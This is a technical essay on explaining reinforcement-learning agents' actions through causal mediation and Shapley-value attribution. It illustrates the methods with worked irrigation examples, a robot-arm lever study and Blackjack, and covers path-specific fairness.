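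The last policy's total of zero correctly predicts that a more humid day would have led to the same amount of water, but it depends on an exact balance between the policy and the crop. If the farmer planted a variety that gains 4 units of weight per unit of humidity instead of 3, the indirect effect would rise to 8 and the total to 2. Humidity would then seem to matter, even though the policy network had not changed.

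An importance vector should therefore give each feature's direct effect, indirect effect and remainder, with their signs, alongside the total. Taking absolute values of the parts doesn't work either, because in the worked example they would be 1 and 6.88, and their sum, 7.88, doesn't correspond to any change in the action.

### Sending the change along chosen arrows

With more than one mediator, "indirect" covers several paths. Suppose the agent also reads soil moisture, M, which rises with humidity and helps the crop grow:

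M = H + noise

C = 2H + M + noise

A = H + 2C − 3M

An extra unit of humidity still adds 3 units of crop weight, but one of those units now comes through the soil. The policy waters less when the soil is wet. On the day in question, humidity is 2, soil moisture is 2 and crop weight is 7, so the noise is 0 for the soil and 1 for the crop. The agent gives 2 + 14 − 6 = 10 units of water.

To get a path-specific effect, Pearl selects the arrows that belong to the chosen paths. Each equation receives the new values along the selected arrows and the original values along all the others. For the path from humidity through the soil and then the crop, with humidity raised to 3, the calculation goes like this:

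1. The soil receives the new humidity, so M becomes 3.
2. The crop receives the old humidity and the new soil moisture, so C becomes 4 + 3 + 1 = 8.
3. The policy receives the old humidity, the new crop weight and the old soil moisture, so A becomes 2 + 16 − 6 = 12.

This path therefore adds 2 units of water. The same procedure gives the other three:

| Path | Effect on the water |
|---|---|
| Humidity → water | +1 |
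| Humidity → crop → water | +4 |
| Humidity → soil → water | −3 |
| Humidity → soil → crop → water | +2 |
| Total | +4 |

### Paths that no experiment can measure

In the third step above, the policy received a soil moisture of 2 while the crop had grown with a soil moisture of 3. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) calls such a variable a recanting witness because its value differs between paths, like the testimony of a witness who changes their story. More exactly, a recanting witness lies on a selected path from the cause to the outcome and also has an unselected path to the outcome.

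They prove that when there is such a variable, even data from every possible experiment can't determine the average path-specific effect without further assumptions. Their example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia, for which patients take antibiotics, and headaches, for which they take painkillers. A doctor might want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia also affects survival directly, so it would have to be present for its direct effect on survival but absent for its effect on antibiotic use. The same question about painkillers can be answered, because in their graph headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

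The proof uses two models that agree on every experiment. A cause Z affects a feature R, both are 0 or 1, and there are three equally common kinds of case:

| Kind of case | Model 1: R when Z = 0, then when Z = 1 | Model 2: R when Z = 0, then when Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Second | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Third | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

In both models R is 1 in two thirds of cases when Z is 0, and in one third when Z is 1. But changing Z changes R in every case in the first model and in only a third of cases in the second. An experiment can't reveal this difference, since each case gets only one value of Z. Suppose a further variable copies R, and the outcome is 1 if R, its copy or a fair coin toss is 1. Suppose also that the outcome receives R as it would be under one value of Z and the copy as it would be under the other. In the first model one of the two is always 1, so the outcome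 is always 1. In the second, both are 0 in a third of cases, where the outcome depends on the coin toss, so the outcome is 1 with probability 5/6 overall.

The replay for the irrigated field gave +2 because additive noise supplies the missing information. It implies that one more unit of humidity that day would have meant exactly one more unit of soil moisture. Avin and colleagues mention that linear models avoid the problem, for much the same reason. The +2 therefore depends on an assumption that can't be checked against the records, like the one behind the mould example. Rerunning the environment's simulator with the same random numbers, if it is available, settles the matter for the simulation but not for a real field.

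Computing the direct effect on one action needs no such assumption, because it only requires feeding altered numbers to the policy. Pearl also shows that data can determine the average direct and indirect effects when the noise terms of different variables are independent, whatever form the equations take.

### What recent work offers instead

One response, proposed by Iván Díaz, is to estimate a different quantity using "recanting twins", which replace the witness in one of its two roles with a random draw. In the field example, the crop might grow with this day's soil moisture while the policy receives a moisture drawn from all days with the relevant humidity. The two values no longer have to belong to the same day, so ordinary data are enough. The resulting effect is zero if the path is inactive for everyone. *General targeted machine learning for modern causal mediation analysis* (2024)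 extends the idea from on-or-off treatments to rules that modify the observed value, such as adding a small amount to a feature, as an importance score does.

Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, checked how well the replacements match the natural effects. The two agree exactly when the outcome is linear and the witness does not interact with the later mediator, as in the toy field. In simulations with interactions and with effects that ran in opposite directions for different individuals, they disagreed about a path's sign in 5 to 43 percent of settings and about the ranking of paths in 15 to 56 percent. Those ranges come from the paper's summary, but its detailed results include a ranking figure of 59.7 percent. The two disagreed about rankings more often as the correlation between the witness's values with and without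 the treatment became more negative, and no data can reveal that correlation.

These error rates are high for anyone who wants to say which chain mattered most. A twin effect is also an average over random draws, so it describes the agent's general behaviour better than it explains one day's watering.

Another approach is to ask only questions that an experiment could answer. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) defines mediation without combining values from different hypothetical worlds, so that future randomized trials can test its claims. Its definition closely matches the nested ones except when there is a recanting witness. These experiments are easy to run on a simulated agent, because an engineer can send one humidity value to the sensor and another to the crop.

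Some paths avoid the difficulty. In the path from humidity to crop to water, for example, soil moisture keeps its old value throughout. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) deals with effects of this form, including cases where nobody measured the witness. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) treats a similar problem with unmeasured common causes. One of its examples is whether adequate prenatal care prevents premature births by preventing preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy.

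### Too many paths to list

If every mediator can affect all the later ones, each subset of the mediators forms a path, so n mediators give 2ⁿ paths. Two mediators give four paths, and seven give 128.

Interactions make the paths' effects harder to separate. Daniel and colleagues count the ways to split a total effect into one effect per path so that the effects sum to the total. Switching the paths one at a time from the old value to the new value gives a valid split, whatever the order. Four paths have 4! = 24 orders, and three mediators give eight paths, which have 8! = 40,320 orders. In the toy field all 24 splits agree because nothing interacts, but they may all differ if the policy multiplies its inputs. Gao and colleagues keep the interactions separate, which avoids choosing an order but produces ten components for just two mediators.

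For an agent, I would group the paths by the first arrow they take. Humidity has three outgoing arrows, so there are three groups: +1 straight to the policy, +4 starting with the crop, and −1 starting with the soil (−3 and +2 together). This requires one replay for each arrow and one with all of them. The interaction is the difference between the effect of all the arrows together and the sum of their separate effects. There are never more groups than arrows leaving the feature. There is never a recanting witness, because every other variable passes on a single value. Avin and colleagues prove that any path-specific effect that experiments can determine is equivalent to one that blocks only arrows leaving the cause.

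The farmer may prefer a different grouping. "How much of this came through the crop?" covers two paths, +4 and +2, and leaves −3 for the soil alone. The answer, 6, is easy to understand, but it again requires soil moisture to have two values at once. Any grouping can also hide a cancellation, as the −1 for the soil does, so a group is worth splitting when its paths have opposite signs.

If nobody cares about the individual mediators, one can treat them as a block and report only +1 direct and +3 indirect.

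### Purposes that need only some of the paths

Pearl argues that the direct effect of the contraceptive pill on thrombosis matters because it reflects a stable biological relationship, whereas the effect through pregnancy depends on things like marital status. Similarly, when an agent moves to another field, its policy responds to the humidity input in the same way, at least for similar states, but the indirect effect through the crop depends on the local crop and needs a new estimate.

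A planned change can also determine which arrows matter. Pearl imagines a manufacturer that wants to remove a drug's side effect, a headache that leads patients to take aspirin. The manufacturer needs to know the drug's effect with the arrow to headaches switched off and everything else unchanged. A farmer has the same kind of question when planning to move the crop to a greenhouse, where the outside humidity no longer affects its growth.

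The best-known case is discrimination. Pearl quotes a 1996 ruling by an American appeals court, in which the test is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age or sex and everything else had been the same. This test describes a direct effect. In hiring, the natural direct effect is the change in the number of men hired if employers treated men's applications as though they came from women. The natural indirect effect is the change if men instead had the qualifications that women have.

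Path-specific fairness distinguishes acceptable causal paths from unacceptable ones. Suppose a hiring agent considers relevant experience and also penalizes career breaks, which are more common among women. A company might accept the path through experience and reject the one through the penalty. But a career break also reduces experience, so it lies on both an accepted path and a rejected one, which makes it a recanting witness. The company then can't determine the average unfair effect from hiring records without an assumption like additive noise. A legal or ethical judgment about which paths count can therefore define an effect that can't be measured from the data alone.

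Forbidding only the direct path may not be enough when decisions affect people's later circumstances. Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, study reinforcement learning agents whose decisions change people's qualifications. They cite earlier work by Hu and colleagues, which found that banning any direct effect of the sensitive attribute can hinder long-term fairness. For example, if a lender ignores group membership and approves everyone who scores at least 5, and a repaid loan raises the borrower's score, a group that starts at 6 moves further ahead of a group that starts at 4.

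Lear and Zhang instead compare how much the two groups can expect their qualifications to improve. They divide the difference between the groups into a direct effect of the policy, an effect that passes through the environment, and a part due to the environment alone. Their analysis suggests that long-term fairness need not conflict with another short-term standard, the fair distribution of the benefits of decisions.

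The indirect paths pose a further problem when the attribute is race. In *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts*, Ou, He and colleagues (2026) argue that race as people live it cannot be set like a treatment, so an "effect of race" is often ill-defined. Researchers can change perceived race, for instance by varying the name on a job application. For an agent, this corresponds to the direct effect, which remains meaningful because researchers can change the race entry in the policy's input. The indirect effect, however, would require saying what the applicant's education and income would have been had they belonged to another race.

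Ou and colleagues avoid this by asking how much of a gap between groups would remain if they had the same distribution of a mediator, such as income or insurance. In American survey data from 2009 and 2016, differences in socioeconomic status and health contributed most to the gaps in medical spending. Insurance also mattered, especially for Hispanic people, but health behaviours contributed little. One could examine an agent's decisions in the same way, for example by giving two groups of applicants the same distribution of incomes and comparing their approval rates. The result would describe groups, so a rejected applicant couldn't learn from it what had decided her case.

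## Dividing credit among features that act through one another

The total effects of features on the same chain overlap, so they don't add up to the action. In the toy field, C = 3H + U and A = H + 2C. Suppose on an average day humidity is 1 and the noise is 0, so the crop weighs 3 and the agent gives 7 units of water. On the day in question humidity was 2, the crop weighed 7 and the agent gave 16 units, which leaves 9 extra units to explain. Humidity was 1 above average, and its total effect accounts for 7 of them. Crop weight was 4 above average, and its total effect accounts for 8. The two add up to 15 instead of 9 because the 6 units that humidity added through the crop count towards both features.

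The overlap doesn't matter if the farmer only wants to know what would have happened on a drier day. Breaking down the 9 extra units by feature, however, requires deciding how much of the shared 6 belongs to each one. Most proposals for dividing it start from the Shapley value.

### The Shapley value and its two open choices

Lloyd Shapley proposed his rule in 1953 for sharing a team's earnings among its members. The members join one at a time, and each receives the amount by which the earnings rise at that moment. Since this depends on who is already there, the rule averages over every order of joining. For features, joining means taking the value it really had:

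φ(i) = sum over S of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

n is the number of features, S ranges over every set of features that excludes i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S have their real values. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Credit in the toy field can be divided by letting each feature change whatever it affects when it joins. If humidity joins first, it gets 7, and crop weight adds 2 because the crop was 1 unit heavier than the humidity explains. If crop weight joins first, it gets 8, and humidity adds only its direct 1. Averaging the two orders gives humidity 4 and crop weight 5, which add up to 9 and split the shared 6 evenly.

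Four properties single out the Shapley value. The credits add up to the difference from the average output, a feature that never changes v gets nothing, interchangeable features get equal credit, and the credits for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of the credits. This uniqueness is less decisive than it sounds, because the properties don't determine v. There are three common ways to fill in the absent features R:

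| Variant | v(S) | Absent features |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | E[f(x_S, X_R)] | Vary as usual, whatever the known features are |
| Conditional | E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] | Vary as on occasions when the known features have these values |
| Causal | E[f(X) given do(X_S = x_S)] | Respond to the known features they depend on |

Much of the literature calls marginal values "interventional". The other choice is which orders of adding features to allow. Asymmetric values drop the requirement of equal treatment and average only over orders in which causes join before their effects. The credits still add up correctly because they do so in every order.

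### One chain, three answers

Heskes and colleagues compare the variants on two features, X1 and X2, with a model that uses only X2. Suppose X1 causes X2, both average 0, and

E[X2 given x1] = 0.8·x1

f = 10·x2

For a case with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5 the output is 5, compared with an average of 0. The variants differ only in the expected output when X1 alone is known:

| Known features | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
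|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| X2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With marginal values, X1 changes nothing in either order, so X1 gets 0 and X2 gets 5. With causal values, if X1 joins first, it gets 8 and X2 gets 5 − 8 = −3. If X2 joins first, it gets 5 and X1 gets 0. The symmetric rule averages the two orders, giving 4 to X1 and 1 to X2. The asymmetric rule uses only the order in which X1 joins first, giving 8 to X1 and −3 to X2.

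X2's credit is −3 because 0.5 is low when X1 is 1. Normally X2 would be 0.8 and the output 8, so the 0.3 shortfall lowered the output by 3. The negative sign is easy to misread because a higher X2 always raises the output and 0.5 is above X2's overall average. If X1 is the season and X2 the temperature, this is a summer day that is warm for the year but cool for summer, and people rent fewer bikes than they usually do in summer. Anyone who shows a −3 to a user should say what it is being compared with.

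Heskes and colleagues then keep the same correlation and change the reason for it:

| Variant | X1 causes X2 | X2 causes X1 | Hidden common cause | Each affects the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (0, 5) | (0, 5) | (0, 5) | (0, 5) |
| Symmetric conditional | (4, 1) | (4, 1) | (4, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Asymmetric conditional | (8, −3) | (0, 5) | (4, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Symmetric causal | (4, 1) | (0, 5) | (0, 5) | (4, 1) |
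| Asymmetric causal | (8, −3) | (0, 5) | (0, 5) | (4, 1) |

The case for causal values is clearest in the column for a hidden common cause. X1 has no direct or indirect effect on the output there, so its causal value is 0, but its conditional value is 4. Restricting the orders doesn't correct the conditional value, since neither feature comes before the other.

Causal values can also separate direct from indirect credit. In the chain, X1's credit of 4 is entirely indirect. In the toy field, humidity's credit of 4 is made up of 1 direct and 3 indirect.

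### The case for conditional values, and an age effect with the wrong sign

Marginal values show what the network uses, but computing them means running the model on states that may never occur. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, credit Aas, Jullum and Løland with first identifying this problem and offering a proper way to estimate conditional values instead. They describe Shapley values as measuring how valuable it is to observe each feature, and conditional values measure that well. The owner of an expensive sensor, for example, may care only about what its reading reveals.

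Conditional credits are a problem for explaining an action because observing an effect also gives information about its cause. Suppose humidity and the noise in crop weight follow bell curves of equal width. If a crop is 4 units heavier than average, we would expect humidity to have been 1.2 above average. The conditional credits in the toy field are then 3.4 for humidity and 5.6 for crop weight, compared with causal credits of 4 and 5. Crop weight gets the extra 0.6 because it is evidence about humidity.

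The same mechanism can reverse the sign of a feature's credit on real data. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, who proposed Shapley Flow, trained a survival model on 18 measurements from 9,932 people and compared a 40-year-old with a 35-year-old. Age raised the predicted risk by 0.10 according to marginal values and by 0.16 according to asymmetric values, but lowered it by 0.26 according to conditional values. The 40-year-old had low serum magnesium, which suggested somebody older than 40. In orders where magnesium came before age, learning the true age therefore lowered the predicted risk. The conditional value sensibly describes what an observer would infer, but it does not measure an effect of age.

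### Letting causes go first

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, question whether equal treatment is desirable. If one feature completely determines another, the two carry the same information, and the symmetric rule splits the credit between them. Someone who knows which is the cause may prefer to give the cause all the credit. This doesn't require a full causal graph, because knowing that a single feature comes before the others is enough to rule out some of the orders in which features can be added.

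They tested the idea on a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They required age, sex, native country and race to join before eight other features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small symmetric value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy. That is a lot for this dataset, because the model is right 85 percent of the time and always guessing the larger class would be right 76 percent of the time. The network could get most of the predictive information in sex from marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours, so a symmetric division spread the credit over those features.

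If effects instead join before their causes, crop weight gets 8 in the toy field and humidity gets 1. Frye and colleagues use a variant of this order to test for discrimination by measuring what a sensitive attribute adds beyond the influences people consider acceptable.

Asymmetric values have a serious weakness when features interact. Heskes and colleagues show this with the XOR function, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. If the inputs are independent fair coin tosses and the output is 1, the credit to divide is 1/2, the difference between the output and its average. Knowing either input alone leaves the output at even odds, so whichever input joins second gets the full 1/2. Averaged over both orders, each input gets 1/4. Adding an arrow of zero strength from X1 to X2 changes neither the inputs nor the function, but X1 must now join first, so the credits for X1 and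 X2 become 0 and 1/2. Reversing the arrow swaps the credits.

A rule meant to favour root causes therefore gives the root cause no credit. Sun and colleagues point out that, in general, a cause that always joins before its effects can't get credit for anything it achieves only jointly with them. With symmetric causal values, a weak arrow makes a small difference and an arrow of zero strength makes none. When Heskes and colleagues trained neural networks on small samples of XOR data, the asymmetric values showed the same jump.

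A feature's asymmetric value also depends on what is above the feature in the graph. In the survival model, serum protein had a marginal value of −0.09 but an asymmetric value of 0, because the researchers had added a group called "blood protein" above it and the group received the credit. Someone who saw only the asymmetric values wouldn't learn that changing serum protein changes the prediction.

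Recent papers disagree about asymmetric values. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) recommends them as an honest measure of the importance of genes, which come before other features in time. *cc-Shapley* (2026) finds that these values treat mediators inconsistently, depending on whether a model predicts an effect from its causes or a cause from its effects. Models of the second kind are common in medicine, where they predict a disease from its symptoms. The inconsistency matters less for agents because a policy's action always comes after its inputs.

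Heskes and colleagues accept asymmetric values when a clear order in time gives the causal order. Otherwise they prefer symmetric values, because errors in the causal graph affect them less. That seems right for agents too. Whether people favour root causes or immediate ones is a separate question that needs experiments.

### Losing credit to one's own effects

Symmetric causal values have a different problem, because listing an intermediate feature can reduce another feature's credit without changing that feature's effect on the output. Let X2 be an exact copy of X1, with both equal to 1 and f = 10·x2. Whichever feature is added first accounts for the whole 10, so averaging over both orders gives each feature 5. If the list also includes a third copy between them in the chain, each of the three gets 3.33, and X1 loses a third of its credit.

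Wang, Wiens and Lundberg object to this because a feature shouldn't become less important when someone lists more of its consequences. In the earlier car example, an arrow from the distance travelled to the distance left would make the two share the credit for braking. Adding the percentage of the road completed as an intermediate feature would reduce both shares, and adding more redundant measurements could push the car's position below a minor feature in the ranking.

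Sun and colleagues also object that X2 may have its value only because of X1, so setting X2 without X1 isn't a coherent way to measure X2's contribution. This objection is less convincing, because a farmer could make the crop heavier with fertilizer on a dry day. But it does show that symmetric causal values mix two questions, since they average over cases where a feature's causes are already in place and cases where they aren't.

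### Giving the credit to arrows

Shapley Flow avoids the split by crediting the graph's arrows. It starts with every variable at its background value and searches the graph from its sources towards the output, following one arrow at a time. At each arrow, it passes on the new value of the variable at the tail and recalculates the variable at the head. Whenever the search reaches the output, every arrow on the path just followed gets credit for the change in the output. The method then averages each arrow's credit over the orders in which the search could have followed the arrows.

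For the toy field, with the average day as background and the noise as a source of its own, the result is:

| Arrow | Credit |
|---|---|
| Humidity → water | 1 |
| Humidity → crop weight | 6 |
| Noise → crop weight | 2 |
| Crop weight → water | 8 |

The credit flowing into crop weight equals the credit flowing out of it (6 + 2 = 8). The marginal values are the credits on the two arrows that enter the policy, 1 from humidity and 8 from crop weight. The asymmetric values are the credits on the arrows that leave the sources, 1 + 6 = 7 for humidity and 2 for the noise. Both sets add up to 9. The two methods disagree because their values come from different places in the same flow. A copy inserted into a chain passes the flow on unchanged.

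Wang, Wiens and Lundberg report that on linear models their method made no errors in either direct or indirect effects, while every other method made errors in at least one. This mostly confirms that the code works, because in a linear model the right answers follow from multiplying coefficients. The method's practical drawbacks are more important. It needs a complete causal graph, whereas asymmetric and causal values can use a rough ordering. Its output is also longer, because a graph usually has more arrows than features, and in the survival example the researchers showed only the ten arrows with the largest credit.

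Shapley Flow can credit an intermediate feature for what it contributes by itself, although Sun and colleagues say it ignores this contribution. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg attach a noise term to each feature in their experiments, and the arrow carrying 2 in the table is the contribution that Sun and colleagues say is missing. The criticism would be true of a graph without noise terms, where crop weight could only pass on what it received from humidity. Sun and colleagues' alternative, DAG-SHAP, also adds arrows instead of features, and averages over orders of arrows that respect the graph. Unlike an asymmetric value, it allows a cause's direct arrow to the output to be added after the arrow from its effect, so the cause can get some of the credit for what the two features produce together.

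### Crediting only what a feature adds

*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) separates what a variable adds from what it inherits from earlier variables. Its example is three trains, each of which may have to wait for the one before. Suppose train A is 10 minutes late, train B waits for it and loses 2 more minutes, and train C waits for B and leaves 12 minutes late. B's total effect on C's delay is 12 minutes, because C would have left on time if B had. B's intrinsic contribution is the 2 minutes it added.

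They don't claim that 2 is the right answer to every question. In another of their examples, three authors take turns writing one section each of a document. The last could also have corrected the others' mistakes, so in the sense of a standard intervention the last author has the most influence. For a bank's revenue, they think the narrower sense is more useful. The driver of a money van could steal the cash, but nobody discussing revenue would count that influence unless such thefts happened somewhat regularly.

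To compute intrinsic contributions, one substitutes the equations into one another until only noise terms are left. In the toy field this gives

A = 7H + 2U

where humidity has no causes in the graph and so counts as its own noise. The contribution of a feature is the amount by which knowing its noise term reduces the uncertainty about the outcome, averaged over all orders in the manner of Shapley. If H and U each have a variance of 1, the water has a variance of 49 + 4 = 53, of which humidity contributes 49 and crop weight 4. The corresponding intervention leaves the crop's dependence on humidity intact and redraws only the crop's own noise.

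This measure describes variation over many days. For a single day, one can instead divide the 9 extra units among the noise terms, which the replay method already has to recover. Humidity then gets 7 and crop weight 2. In the worked chain the result is (8, −3), since X2's noise was −0.3. These results match the asymmetric values, but the two methods differ in cases where asymmetric values give poor results. The noise terms don't cause one another, so every order is allowed, and adding an arrow of zero strength in the XOR example leaves each input's credit at 1/4. A copy adds no noise, so it gets no credit, however many copies the list contains.

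The result depends on the equations as well as the graph. Janzing and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with a random key, so that the encrypted text is statistically unrelated to the message. The message gets half a bit of credit per binary digit if the equation for the encrypted text includes it, but none if the equation treats the encrypted text as pure noise, even though both equations fit the same records. They see this as a strength, because the message did contribute, as anyone with the key can confirm. It is still a reason for caution when the equations are fitted to data.

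Intrinsic credit also changes when someone adds an upstream cause to the graph. In Wang and colleagues' irrigation simulation, the previous day's humidity and the day's precipitation determine today's humidity. If nothing else affects it, adding those two variables to the graph reduces its intrinsic contribution to zero. Zero is correct for someone asking where the extra water originally came from, but it would badly mislead someone asking whether humidity matters to the agent.

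If users need one number per feature and the numbers have to add up, assigning credit to noise terms seems the best choice for an agent whose equations are known. Each number then measures how much the action changed because that feature departed from what its causes would predict. If only a rough causal ordering is known, symmetric causal values are safer than asymmetric ones unless the ordering is temporal. In many cases the credit doesn't need to be divided, and it is better to report the total effects and mention that they overlap.

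### A robot arm and its lever

Remman, Strümke and Lekkas tried the causal variant on a physical system. Their agent controls a small robot arm that must move a lever from one random angle to another. The agent learned in two simulators before the researchers ran it on the real arm. Its state has eight features: three joint angles, the opening of the gripper, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and desired angles. Its four actions move the shoulder, elbow and wrist, and open or close the gripper.

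The researchers recorded 15 episodes and picked three moments from two of them, when the arm was pushing the lever, grasping it and pulling it. They explained each action separately with KernelSHAP, a standard program that computes marginal values, and with causal SHAP, their Python version of the software by Heskes and colleagues. The second program needed a causal ordering, and they gave it this one:

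1. Desired lever angle
2. The three joint angles
3. Gripper opening and the two distances
4. Current lever angle

Compared with KernelSHAP, Causal SHAP generally gave less credit to the distances and more to the joint angles in all three moments. The difference was largest during the pull, when KernelSHAP gave the two distances over half of the total credit for three of the four actions. During the grasp, however, one joint angle got about the same credit from both methods, and another got more from KernelSHAP for the wrist movement.

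Because of limits in the software, the ordering included two false statements. The first was that the desired lever angle affects the other features. It neither affects them nor depends on them, but the program required a place for every feature, and the researchers put this one first because the effects of other features could have passed through it anywhere later. This did little damage, as the feature got about the same credit from both methods, which suggests that the program estimated its influence on the others as close to zero. The second was that the joint angles affect the gripper opening. The program couldn't represent features that share an effect without also influencing one another, and the researchers didn't check how this affected the scores.

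At the moment of grasping, causal SHAP gave the current lever angle the lowest credit of all the features. This looks wrong, because an arm can hardly grasp a lever without using its position. Remman and colleagues suspect that some of the lever angle's credit went to features earlier in the causal ordering. A likely reason is that the ordering stays the same for the whole episode, although the arm can move the lever only while touching it. Before contact, the causal graph should have no arrow from the joints to the lever.

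The researchers conclude that the causal explanations agree better with human intuition, but they didn't ask any users. They argue for the joint angles on the grounds that the agent controls the joints and can't control something without knowing where it is. They acknowledge that the distances could supply part of that information. The study shows that the choice of Shapley value changes the explanation of a real robot's behaviour. Because it covers only three moments and there is no known right answer, it can't show which explanation is better.

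### What the software can do

The R package shapr offers marginal values and both symmetric and asymmetric versions of conditional and causal values. The user lists groups of features in causal order and says for each group whether a hidden common cause links its members. The package can explain any model with a single numerical output, so a user would explain a robot's four actions one at a time. It takes the same kind of ordered list as the program that Remman and colleagues used, so users would presumably have to make the same false statements. It also has a Python wrapper, shaprpy, which Jullum and colleagues describe as less mature than the R package.

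Heskes and colleagues ran four of the variants on the bike-rental data, ordering the features with the trend over time first, the season next and the weather last. The two asymmetric versions, conditional and causal, gave nearly identical results, with large credits for season and almost none for temperature. The symmetric conditional and marginal versions did the opposite. The asymmetric results were so close because, as Heskes and colleagues prove, the two methods give the same values when no group has a hidden common cause, and here only the season group had one.

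Restricting the orders also reduces computation. With seven features there are 128 possible sets of known features, but only 20 respect the ordering in this example. In *Beyond Shapley*, Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026) analyze the case where one feature causes all the others, which are otherwise unrelated. They prove that ordinary conditional values then probably have no efficient algorithm, even for a model that uses a single feature, while asymmetric values for a decision tree take only polynomial time. The result doesn't extend to neural networks, which are hard to handle even when all the features are independent. For a neural policy one has to approximate, which Companeetz and colleagues do by drawing random orders that respect the graph.

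The method that Ng and colleagues call Causal SHAP, which is unrelated to the robot study's program of the same name, learns the graph from data. It then changes the division of credit in three steps:

1. For each path from a feature to the outcome, multiply the strengths of the arrows along it. Add up the paths to get the feature's total effect, W.
2. Multiply the feature's causal Shapley value by its share of all the total effects, |W| divided by the sum of every feature's |W|.
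3. Rescale the results so that they add up to the difference from the average output.

In the toy field, the causal Shapley values are 4 for humidity and 5 for crop weight, and the total effects per unit are 7 and 2. The products are 28 and 10, so dividing the 9 extra units in proportion gives humidity 6.6 and crop weight 2.4. These numbers are hard to interpret. The causal Shapley values already include the indirect effects, and the second step counts them again. A total effect per unit also depends on the unit. If the farmer recorded crop weight in units ten times as large, its total effect per unit would rise from 2 to 20, and humidity's credit would fall from 6.6 to 2.0 on the same day with the same policy. Standardizing the features first would prevent this, but it would make the credit for one day depend on how much each feature varies on other days.

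The total effects in the first step are effects on the real outcome, not on the model's output. A feature with no causal path to the outcome gets no credit even if the model relies on it, so a developer using the method could miss the kind of fault they are looking for. This matters less for a policy, as long as the outcome is the action itself.

The tests by Ng and colleagues don't settle whether the method divides credit well. In their first synthetic dataset, its estimates differed from the reference values by a total squared error of 0.017, compared with 1.636 for the next best method. (The paper calls these root mean squared errors, but the ranking is the same either way.) No feature in that dataset acts on the outcome through another, so there was no shared credit to divide. In the second dataset, diet and sleep affect heart risk through body mass index. The researchers left body mass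 index out of the comparison because its reference value was hard to interpret, so they didn't test how the method divides credit between a cause and its mediator. On two medical datasets, the method scored 0.8594 and 0.6271 on a standard measure of ranking accuracy, while the best alternatives scored 0.8589 and 0.6263. These differences are negligible because scores varied by about 0.02 between runs.

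## Following a chain back through earlier steps

A humid Monday can affect how much an agent waters on Wednesday. The crop grows faster, the agent gives the heavier crop more water, and the water adds to the next day's growth. An importance vector for Wednesday's state can't show this, because that state no longer includes Monday's humidity.

### Joining copies of the one-step model

Wang and colleagues reach earlier steps by placing copies of their causal graph end to end, one for each time step. In a dated version of the toy field, suppose that watering also helps the crop to grow:

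C(tomorrow) = 3H(today) + 0.25A(today) + U

A(today) = H(today) + 2C(today)

To find out what Monday's humidity did, one recovers every day's noise terms from the records, raises Monday's humidity by 1 and works forward:

1. Monday's water rises by 1. Monday's crop weight depends on Sunday, so it stays the same.
2. Tuesday's crop is heavier by 3 + 0.25 = 3.25, and the agent gives it 6.5 more units of water.
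3. Wednesday's crop is heavier by 0.25 × 6.5 = 1.625, and the agent gives it 3.25 more units.

The effect then halves every day. By Wednesday it comes entirely through the agent's own decisions, because without Tuesday's extra water, Wednesday's crop would have weighed the same.

How far back a copy reaches depends on the length of a step. In Lunar Lander, Wang and colleagues found that features of the previous step scored much like those of the current one, since little changes between steps. The exception was the craft's angle, which mattered more at the previous step than at the current one in the middle of the descent. They attributed this to knock-on effects on the trajectory. Their recorded landings averaged about 250 steps, so tracing an action back to the start of a landing would take hundreds of copies.

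Every copy uses the same equations, because Wang and colleagues assume that the mechanisms don't change over time. This makes the method practical, since one set of equations can be fitted to all the recorded steps. Suppose, though, that a unit of humidity adds 1 unit of weight to a seedling and 5 to a mature plant. An equation fitted to both might give 3. The estimated effect of Monday's humidity on Tuesday's water, through the crop alone, would then be 6 units, when the true effect is 2 early in the season and 10 late in it. Adding the crop's growth stage to the graph would solve this but would require a more complicated equation. An agent that is still learning causes a similar problem, because old recordings describe a policy it no longer follows.

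Small errors also grow along the chain. If the fitted effect of watering on the crop were 0.3 instead of 0.25, the estimate for Tuesday would be 6.6 instead of 6.5, but the estimate for the following Tuesday would be more than three times too large.

### Blackjack

Wang and colleagues demonstrate the joined model on Blackjack. The player draws cards to get as close as possible to 21 without going over. The state has three features: the total of the player's hand, whether the hand has a usable ace (one that can count as 11 without taking the total past 21), and the dealer's visible card. The player either draws another card or sticks, which ends the game. The agent learned its policy by playing complete games and averaging their results.

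The graph links the hand, ace, dealer's card and action at one step to those at the next. A change in the previous hand can therefore affect the current hand directly or by changing the previous action. Wang and colleagues fitted the equations to 50,000 games.

Those games supplied only about 76,000 samples, or roughly one and a half per game. Few of them can have lasted long enough to show how the first hand affects the fourth decision. The five-step model avoids the need for long games by joining copies of equations learned mostly from short ones. This is reasonable for Blackjack because the rules never change, the simulated deck never runs out, and the agent had finished learning.

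Most of the action-based scores were zero, because a one-point change in the hand changes the decision only when the hand is right next to the threshold for sticking. Fewer of the scores based on Q-values were zero. They were highest at the first step, where the hand was closest to that threshold. The ace scored highest at the second and fifth steps, where gaining or losing a usable ace would have changed the best action.

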